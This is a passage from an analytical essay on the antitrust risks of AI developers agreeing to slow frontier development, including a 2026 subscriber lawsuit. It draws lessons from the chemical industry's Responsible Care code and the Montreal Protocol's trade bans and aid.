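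The next table applies these cases to what an AI coalition might do.

| Coalition's action | Closest cases | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to pause | Professional Engineers | Condemned outright, or judged under the rule of reason with the safety defense in doubt | Fixed dates, and penalties for resuming early |
| Adopting a shared test | Allied Tube, Hydrolevel | Rule of reason | Rivals controlling the vote or the interpretation |
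| Jointly refusing to supply a holdout | Fashion Originators' Guild, Northwest Wholesale Stationers | Condemned outright if the group controls something essential | Having no lenient supplier left outside the group |

The legal risk of a pause also depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but much more if developers sign a commitment to stop, because one company's failed test then reduces what another company can sell.

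### Buist v. Anthropic

A court may soon have to consider parts of this argument. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei proposed the slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are asking for three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement.

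The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei's essay is the alleged offer, and the other leaders' replies are the alleged acceptance. The complaint also relies on earlier private contacts, which Levine (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a joint statement in July about the pressure not to slow down alone, and company representatives allegedly met regularly after that. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief said the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

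Subscription prices have not risen, but the plaintiffs say they are being overcharged because the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth $2 a month less than it would have been. They would lose $240 million a year, or $720 million once damages are tripled. A developer's lawyers would take a claim of that size seriously even if they expected to win.

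The claim has several weak points. The plaintiffs admit that the slowdown hasn't yet affected any product, because the agreement is new and models take months to develop. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the harm is still hard to see. To prove it, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good models would have become without the agreement, which even the developers can't predict very well.

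It is also unclear whether the four companies agreed to anything definite. Their leaders hadn't settled what "slow" meant, and saying that a rival is right is not the same as promising to do what it proposes. On this point, the case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the July statement and the weeks of joint work involved the other three companies, leaving little more than Musk's public support as evidence that it agreed.

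Other facts help the plaintiffs more. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the plaintiffs don't need to prove that they are, because sincerity is no defense after the engineers' case. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, lawyers will probably advise the next developer not to ask for a waiver.

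The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

As of October 3, all four companies had received the complaint and none had answered it. Their answers were due on October 14 and 15, and the judge had scheduled the first case conference for December 23. The court had not yet approved a class of subscribers or tested any of the allegations.

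### Lawful ways to cooperate

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work without an antitrust exemption than the talk about waivers suggests. But the arrangements with the least antitrust risk mostly have little effect on a developer that stays out.

Developers could set safety norms through a standards body. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts judge such a body's standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government in advance owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. To qualify, the body needs an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so a developer that packed a committee would still be exposed to antitrust liability. Developers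 can also ignore a voluntary standard.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes similar protection for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers experiments, testing and exchanges of research data, so it would suit a shared testing program. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Congress could amend it to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger. Another model is a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

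Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process is slow, and a letter can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The department and the FTC also used to publish general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions doesn't seem to extend to guidance. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines.

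Developers could avoid contracts with one another by each hiring the same auditor, which would run the tests and tell a developer when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, though still risky. Courts sometimes treat separate contracts with a common partner as a single agreement, especially if each company signed because it knew the others would, and a developer facing a race would want that assurance.

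An exemption passed by Congress would remove most of the legal risk but leave leading developers with the power that the critics fear. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to named activities, make it expire and require a public body to approve each agreement, and with those conditions it would start to resemble regulation.

Legally, the simplest solution is for the government to order the restraint. If a statute required developers to stop at a given capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The order would also bind every developer within reach of US law, whether or not it had joined a coalition. Encouragement from officials would protect developers much less. In 1940, oil companies convicted of price-fixing argued that officials had known of their scheme and approved it, but the Supreme Court upheld the convictions because Congress had never authorized the scheme.

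### The exemption request in late 2026

The companies seem to have had little success in Washington. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that even before the request, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. Ferguson and the administration then met the request with suspicion. The complaint in Buist noted that Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

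In mid-November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat safety cooperation among AI developers. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters. One asked for prompt replies to requests for these letters, and also warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

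Others disagreed about what the guidance could allow. One thought that agencies should not trade competition against safety, and that the engineers' case may forbid it. This person still wanted guidance, because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another favored regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep it safe. Another thought a standards organization might be enough. At least one was open to an exemption, and thought that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

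The panel was discussing whether developers may cooperate, which is an easier question than whether they may penalize developers that refuse to. An expert could approve of a shared test and still object if the developers who wrote it tried to stop a rival from buying chips because it had refused the test.

### Why the strongest levers carry the most legal risk

The features that make a coalition effective also tend to make the case against it easier to prove. Felstead notes that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause work, but would also show a court what the companies agreed. A minimum participation clause would likewise give a plaintiff a very clear record of rivals acting together.

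The fear of lawsuits may already have weakened cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks they may have avoided unreleased ones because of antitrust law. Outside evaluation is most useful before release, when it can still shorten the time a developer can cheat undetected.

AI suppliers could try to reduce the risk by sharing a standard but enforcing it separately, as the card brands did. An open standards body would publish a safety test, and each cloud company would decide for itself whether to rent chips to developers that fail it.

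A cloud company that decides alone to refuse service to a developer that rejects the safety norms faces fairly low legal risk, but it puts little pressure on that developer. If nine out of ten cloud companies make the same decision separately, that may also be legal, though they would have to convince a court that they hadn't planned it together. If they did agree on it, the developer would have almost no other provider to use, and it would also have a strong legal case against all nine.

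## Whether a code without penalties changes its laggards: the chemical industry

A coalition can avoid most of this legal risk by not penalizing anyone. American chemical makers more or less did that with Responsible Care, their industry's safety and environmental code. Their trade association required every member to adopt it but had little power over members that ignored it, partly because of antitrust law. Chemical plants had to report their pollution to the government, so researchers could check whether members behaved differently from companies that never joined.

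### One company's accident, everybody's reputation

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole chemical industry. Dow's own good conduct therefore did little for its image among the more distant group. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the code to the realization that companies could only repair this shared reputation together.

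The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, and a dozen members signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had been careful enough. In 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The association made signing a condition of membership that year and later added six detailed codes of practice. Accounts differ on whether the main American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed in 1988 or 1989, but its members ratified the code in October 1989.

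A shared reputation gives large companies a reason to care about safety at small ones. Suppose an accident at a small plant would cost the rest of the industry $1 billion in lost trust and new regulation, and $50 million of equipment would prevent it. The small company might not buy the equipment, because most of the harm would fall on others. But a large company that would bear a fifth of the industry's loss would save a net $150 million by paying for the equipment itself. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, quotes the head of Du Pont's Australian business, who told an industry conference that chemical makers were only as strong as their "weakest link" on safety.

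Some direct evidence indicates that the companies shared a reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one American chemical company's accident did to others grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. This explains why companies wanted a code. But if the existence of a code protects them from each other's accidents, they have less reason to make sure everybody follows it.

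### What members promised

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices in areas such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. The codes specified what companies should manage but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

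Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the forms. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, members had no deadline at first, and only the consultant who tabulated the answers knew how any particular company was doing.

The coalition was large by output but small by number of companies. The American association had about 180 members in the late 1990s, and they produced most of the industry's output by volume. In Canada, members had more than 90% of manufacturing capacity. But of the roughly 1,500 American chemical companies in the best-known study of the code, only 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Those members owned about a third of the plants.

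### Members compared with non-members

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their releases of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, including a few years before the code.

The study weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. It then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. Its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

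Member companies in 1990 tended to be large, focused on chemicals and well known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which companies they recognized. Members also tended to pollute more than similar companies in the same branch of the industry, and to work in the dirtier branches.

From 1990 on, members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes, but unlikely to be due to chance. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the code had not made members improve faster, but cautious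 about concluding that it had slowed them down.

Members got cleaner, and the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But King and Lenox found that after the code began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. An effective code should have raised the rate more among members, unless it worked mainly on non-members. King and Lenox thought this was possible, because the code may have drawn the attention of campaigners and neighbors to the companies that had not signed.

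### Bad joiners and slackening members

A program suffers from *adverse selection* when it attracts the companies with the most to hide. A heavy polluter had good reasons to join Responsible Care. After an accident, it could say it had followed the industry's accepted practices, and outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from a careful member. It could also learn from cleaner companies.

Adverse selection can make a code's members look worse than non-members even if the code doesn't change any company's emissions. Suppose five companies emit 100 tons a year each and another five emit 40 tons each. If four of the dirtier companies and one of the cleaner ones join, members emit 88 tons on average and non-members 52.

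Members may also slacken after they join, which economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose all ten companies had been cutting emissions by 10% a year, and the five members slow to 6% because campaigners now leave them alone. The air is then dirtier than it would have been without the code. King and Lenox found good evidence of adverse selection but only weak evidence of slackening.

A coalition can reduce adverse selection by inspecting applicants before it admits them, but it can prevent slackening only by continuing to check its members. The threat of expulsion may help with both, since a company that expects to be thrown out has less reason to join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four trade association programs covering more than 4,000 American firms. The programs that had expelled members avoided adverse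 selection, and the others were less successful. With only four programs, other differences between them could explain the result. But if an AI coalition admitted any developer willing to sign, its members, like the chemical makers, could end up with a worse safety record than the holdouts.

### Separating the code from the companies that chose it

If dirty companies are more likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead in either direction. These companies might have easy improvements still to make, which would make the code look more effective than it is, or old equipment that is expensive to replace, which would make the code look useless.

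Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to get around this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. When a company joins, all its plants become members. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the required work, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If plants enrolled for such outside reasons pollute more or less than similar plants, membership is the likely cause.

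This doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so the researchers also used other predictors of membership, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. That predictor is less convincing, because those early members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution. Statistical tests found no sign of a problem, but such tests can't prove that a predictor is valid.

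In this early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership had no clear effect on pollution per employee. The estimates were compatible with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, the two economists concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have offset nearly four years of that decline.

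The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the sample and the method, so 15.9% shouldn't be treated as precise. The direction is more reliable, because neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox, who used a different method.

In the early version, membership did the least harm at plants that were already polluting heavily, and may have helped a few of them. Shared know-how could explain this, since the dirtiest plants have the most to learn. But the code significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants, so most laggards probably changed little.

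### Accidents

The same two economists got a much more favorable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. They counted accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The favorable result comes from estimating how many accidents the same plants would have had if their owners had not joined. To make that estimate, the economists used the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that has to cut those releases by law gives up less by joining the code, but pollution controls such as chimney filters shouldn't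 themselves prevent falls or explosions.

The next table gives the estimates from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the same research.

| Type of accident | Yearly rate per 100 members' plants had they stayed out | Yearly rate as members |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Linked to the code or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 |
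| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 (difference not significant) |

The middle column can't be right, because accidents linked to the code or to process safety are a subset of all accidents and can't outnumber them. The estimates are imprecise because the data contained only 304 accidents, and even the main result was statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. When the economists instead compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The code may well have reduced accidents in its early years, but probably by less than 69%.

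Still, it makes sense that a code without penalties would do more about accidents than about pollution. An accident costs the company money through lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by being more careful. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbors. The compliance cost *C* of many safety practices was close to zero or even negative, so companies needed only a reminder. Zuckerberg argues roughly the same thing when he says AI labs already have an incentive to be careful, but the chemical evidence suggests that this holds only for harms the company itself would pay for.

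### Outside auditors and public reporting

By the late 1990s the American association had accepted some of the criticism and begun to require each member to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. It also offered a voluntary review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had procedures, not whether they worked, and the company decided who could see the results. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000.

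Members were slow to become more open. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in 1992 in which campaigners phoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about policies that the code required companies to make public. The response rate was 58%, and only 17% of the plants that responded answered every question. When the test was repeated in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

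In 2002 the association decided to require its members to be certified by independent auditors. The rule took effect in 2005, and all members had to get their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

The auditors don't seem to have made plants safer. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. They found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. In the 2014 draft, they also found that membership itself no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the early gains had worn off or the rest of the industry had caught up.

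Certification may have had a different effect on pollution. Li and colleagues cite 2013 work by Vidovic, Khanna and Michael Delgado, which found that members cut their pollution by more than non-members after certification began. They suggest that auditors help only where companies have little reason of their own to comply. This explanation fits the earlier results well, but it rests on one change in one industry, and something else around 2005 could have affected members and non-members differently.

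Campaigners thought the whole approach was inadequate. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* listed three accidents, one of which killed a worker, within a few weeks in 2003 at one chemical plant in Baton Rouge, and called for mandatory federal standards. Three accidents at one plant are too few to tell whether the code reduced accidents in general, though they show that it couldn't guarantee safety.

### Peer pressure instead of expulsion

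The American association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code. By 2002, more than a decade after the code began, the association said it had not expelled anybody. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to do better. The Canadian association had asked one member to leave for neglecting the code's requirements on public outreach.

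The other members have legitimate reasons not to expel a laggard. They would lose their influence over it, and its next accident would still damage their reputation. But keeping it makes the code less credible.

The associations relied on embarrassing lagging members and helping them improve. In Canada, chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to report their progress, and an association official thought that few could bear to admit failure to the group. Large companies helped smaller ones install emission controls. In 1996 the American association began giving the names of lagging members to its board's Responsible Care committee, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send the ranking to all of them.

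Canada offers the best case for this approach. The Canadian association reported that members' emissions, apart from carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew, and that workplace injuries and transport accidents also fell. But members supplied these figures themselves, and there was no comparison with similar companies outside the code. The law also required some of the cuts, such as those in ozone-depleting chemicals. Moffet and colleagues interviewed officials and environmental advocates who agreed that the code was important in getting all members, not just a few leaders, to cut emissions. If they were right, peer pressure did reach laggards in Canada, where the association had about 70 members and a chief executive could know most of the others. Peer pressure may be much harder to apply among 180 members. There are even fewer leading AI developers, so embarrassment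 should work better among them, although they are also fiercer rivals.

American researchers found more mixed results when they studied 16 mid-sized members in the mid-1990s. According to Nash, some of the companies had rethought how they worked, while others had only written down what they were already doing or used the code for publicity.

### Companies outside the association

The critical-mass view predicts that a coalition with most of an industry's output will put growing pressure on the rest. Responsible Care gained only about 30 American companies in six years, and well over 1,000 stayed out. This is only weak evidence against tipping points, because the association hardly penalized anyone, and without a penalty no coalition is large enough to bind those who refuse to join. The case fits the second view better, because the code was broad and shallow, and its membership figures made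 it look more effective than it was.

But researchers can't rule out that the code influenced outsiders in other ways. If non-members cleaned up because campaigners began targeting them, or because they copied members' methods, comparing the two groups would understate the code's effect. Nobody has data on a similar American chemical industry without Responsible Care. The pollution studies also measured only one part of the code, and disasters on the scale of Bhopal are too rare for any of the studies to show much about them.

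A code can also affect outsiders through the courts, as the Canadian companies' lawyers had feared. Canadian judges consider normal industry practice when they decide whether a polluter took reasonable care, so a widely adopted code could raise the standard for everybody. In a 1996 settlement, however, an Alberta court ordered a polluter to get certified under an international environmental standard rather than Responsible Care, even though the polluter was applying to join the association.

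The code had its clearest effect on the distributors that store and deliver chemicals. Members were supposed to check how their distributors handled products, and all 16 of the mid-sized companies began doing so. A handful stopped using distributors that fell short. Because manufacturers were asking about distributors' environmental practices, the distributors' trade association created its own code in 1991, which became stricter than the manufacturers' code in some ways. In 1994 the association began requiring an outside firm to check each member's written policies, and in 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to take part. Distributors also faced a different inspection from every supplier, so in 1998 the association voted for a single on-site audit by an outside firm. It expelled nine more companies for refusing that audit.

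The chemical makers had more success binding their distributors than binding one another, which supports the view that control of access matters more than the size of the coalition. A distributor that lost its suppliers had nothing to sell, and a manufacturer could drop a distributor without needing its rivals to do the same. A group of 18 manufacturers shared the cost of inspecting distributors' sites so that each could decide whom to do business with. But nobody had yet measured whether the distributors' stricter code made them cleaner or safer.

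## What brought the ozone holdouts in

Responsible Care had little effect on companies outside it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), by contrast, combined a minimum participation clause with a ban on trade with outsiders and, from 1990, money for poorer countries that joined. Every country eventually joined. The members were states, with powers that no company has, but the treaty is unusually good evidence of what brings in the last holdouts.

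The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, sprays and electronics factories, and halons, which they used to put out fires. Both were cheap, but they rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. A ton does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country that kept using CFCs still benefited from other countries' cuts.

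### The two-thirds threshold

To take effect on January 1, 1989, the Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives consumption figures for 20 countries and regions. The United States used about 32% of their 1986 total and the European Community 30%. If either had refused, the treaty would have needed nearly everybody else, so each came close to having a veto like the giant's in the ten-developer example.

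The threshold also meant that a ban on trade with outsiders would cover most of the world market from the start. But negotiators had based the threshold on use at the time, when China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people but used only about 4% of the 20-country total. If the two had grown to 0.3 kilograms per person, the most the treaty allowed developing countries, they would have used about 600,000 tons a year, more than half of what all 20 countries used in 1986. A coalition could therefore pass the threshold without the countries that would matter most later.

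The first version of the Protocol required fairly little. Rich members had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and stop increasing their use of halons. By 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all use of halons by the end of 1993 and of CFCs by the end of 1995. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, although in practice they have decided by consensus. They could therefore avoid Barrett's choice between a narrow, deep treaty and a broad, shallow one by starting shallow and going deeper once countries had joined. A member that disliked the new terms could leave, but would then face the trade ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines the Protocol as a precedent for AI treaties, reports that no state has withdrawn.

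### The cost of staying out

The trade restrictions came in stages.

| Trade with non-members | What members did |
|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Banned them from January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Banned them from January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Listed the products in May 1992, with a year to ban them |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Considered a ban and dropped the idea in 1993 |

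The 1987 version banned only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Rich members could continue, but from 1993 they would have had to count those exports as part of their own consumption. A country that made 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-member would have counted as using 80 tons before 1993 and 100 afterward. It would have had to cut use at home to stay within its limit, so it had a reason to persuade its customers to join. In 1990 the members replaced this rule with an export ban that applied to all of them.

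A country that refused to sign could still escape the bans by following the rules and supplying data to prove it. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the responsible committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 of them.

Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country $60 million a year. The country earns $100 million a year from selling refrigerators abroad, and losing all its imported CFCs would cost it another $20 million. If it stays out of the treaty, it loses some of its refrigerator sales and CFC imports, and both losses grow in proportion to the treaty members' share of the world market. It can also sell CFCs to other outsiders, which is worth $30 million a year if no country has joined and nothing if every other country has.

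| Members' share of the world market | Penalty, $ million | Gain from staying out, $ million | Net penalty, $ million | Joins without aid? | Joins with $45 million in aid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 24 | 0 | No | No |
| 40% | 48 | 18 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 60% | 72 | 12 | 60 | Yes, just | Yes |
| 80% | 96 | 6 | 90 | Yes | Yes |

The ozone treaty's trade ban made staying out less profitable as the coalition grew, whereas the last AI developer to refuse a slowdown would gain the most. Without the ban, CFC factories could have moved to the remaining outsiders and sold their output back to members, so each new member would have made staying out more profitable. The OECD called the ban's effect an "accelerator", because outsiders had a smaller market left each time a country joined. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models the timing of treaties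 in a similar way, with spillovers among members speeding up a treaty and spillovers among non-members slowing it down.

The ban is much less effective against a country that sells all its refrigerators at home. That country would lose at most $20 million, so without aid it would stay out even if every other country had joined. If it also made its own CFCs, it would lose nothing. China and India, with their huge home markets, were probably closer to this case.

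### How membership grew

Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members met in London in June 1990. Those that stayed out saw ozone depletion as a problem rich countries had caused, and a ten-year delay in their obligations wasn't enough to win them over. China and India said they would join only if they got adequate financial help.

The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra cost of compliance in developing countries. Its budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 1997 the Protocol had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or user of ozone-depleting substances.

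The Montreal Protocol reached universal membership when East Timor joined in September 2009, according to de Anzizu's *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023). This took 22 years, although the countries that mattered most for ozone joined in about the first five. By 2014 every member had also ratified the first four amendments, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. A fifth, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers chemicals that warm the climate, and dozens of members were slow to accept it.

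### Why the holdouts joined

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans brought holdouts into the treaty. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost much more than any aid would cover. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. Korea joined in 1992. The OECD, drawing on a 1996 study by the policy researcher Duncan Brack, treats it as perhaps the most important case of the bans working.

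Korean factories mostly used CFCs to clean electronics, so the finished goods contained none. The members dropped their plan to restrict goods made this way in 1993, because inspectors could detect the chemicals only at great expense or not at all. The members therefore could not have carried out the threat that probably did the most to persuade Korea to join.

China and India are the best evidence for payments. In the holdout's condition, a payment *S* for complying works just like an extra penalty:

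*P* + *S* − *F* ≥ *C*

A successful penalty costs the coalition almost nothing because nobody has to impose it, but members must pay *S* every time a payment works. Payments can also tempt countries to hold out for more. The Fund limited this temptation by paying only agreed extra costs, and only to developing countries that used little of the chemicals. The Fund was also cheap for what it bought. In 1997, the World Bank had $250 million of the Fund's projects and expected them to eliminate more than 50,000 tons of the chemicals, at less than $5,000 a ton.

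The trade bans may also have kept the paying countries in the Protocol. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments work only if the payers are committed to staying. A rich country that left the Protocol to save its contribution would have risked its own trade.

Nobody can cleanly separate the two explanations, because the London meeting both created the Fund and extended the export ban. The OECD seems roughly right that the Fund brought in China and India, and that once they were in, the trade bans made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else.

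Others give more credit to substitutes. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs a year, and Americans owned $128 billion of equipment that relied on them. Industry insisted that it had no affordable alternative. But in October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, had announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. The incentives mattered because a company had little reason to build a factory for a more expensive chemical while CFCs stayed legal, so the substitutes were partly a result of expected regulation.

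Alternatives to CFCs turned out to be cheaper than forecast. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning and saved over $300,000 a year. When compliance is cheap or even profitable, a small penalty is enough to bind a holdout. The lower costs help explain why rich members accepted tighter deadlines and often beat them, but they explain less about China and India, which still wanted money before they would join.

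A fourth explanation is that rich countries acted for their own benefit. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) observes that for some countries, including the United States, cutting these chemicals was worthwhile even if no other country did, so they didn't need a coalition. It attributes part of the Montreal Protocol's success, compared with the Kyoto climate treaty, to how the United States judged its own interest.

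Britain complicates this account, because it was far more reluctant than the United States to limit the chemicals, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) noted in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. It may have had less to gain. Dutch and American researchers later estimated that by 2100 the controls would prevent about 6,500 skin cancers a year per million Americans but only 3,400 per million Europeans. Self-interest can explain why the coalition had a strong core from the beginning, but not why poorer countries joined, since they would have gained from American cuts anyway.

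### Trade agreements and later amendments

A country that hasn't ratified an amendment to the Protocol counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covers, and the trade bans apply to it. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, used this to test whether countries with more trade at stake ratify sooner. For the four amendments from 1990 to 1999, they estimated how a country's chance of ratifying in a given year changed with the number of regional trade agreements it belonged to. They also counted clauses in those agreements that required countries to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol.

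The ranges below come from two statistical methods.

| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

If a country had a 10% chance of ratifying the London amendment in a given year, one more trade agreement would have raised it to about 14%. The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size depends heavily on the method. Lundberg and colleagues preferred the method that removes lasting differences between countries. It can't remove changes within a country. For example, a new government keen on foreign trade might sign trade agreements and ratify treaties in the same few years for unrelated reasons.

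The study also leaves out the 1987 Protocol itself. Most countries had joined it before 1994, when a trade agreement first contained an ozone clause. So the study supports the idea that trade interests speed up joining, but it can't show that the original bans brought in Korea or any other country.

### A threat that members seldom carried out

By the late 1990s the trade bans affected few countries, because almost every country had joined the treaty. The members never drew up lists of products containing the chemicals they added to the treaty in 1990 and 1992. They were also lenient with members that broke the rules. When Russia missed its deadline in 1996, the other members recommended more international aid for it. As of 2022 they had never suspended a member.

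The trade bans may have gone unused because the threat of them was enough to make countries join. They would also have gone unused if the threat had been irrelevant and countries had joined to get money or substitutes, or out of concern for the ozone layer. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing countries that had different amounts of trade to lose. Korea's accession and research on later amendments both suggest that the threat mattered, though neither shows how much.

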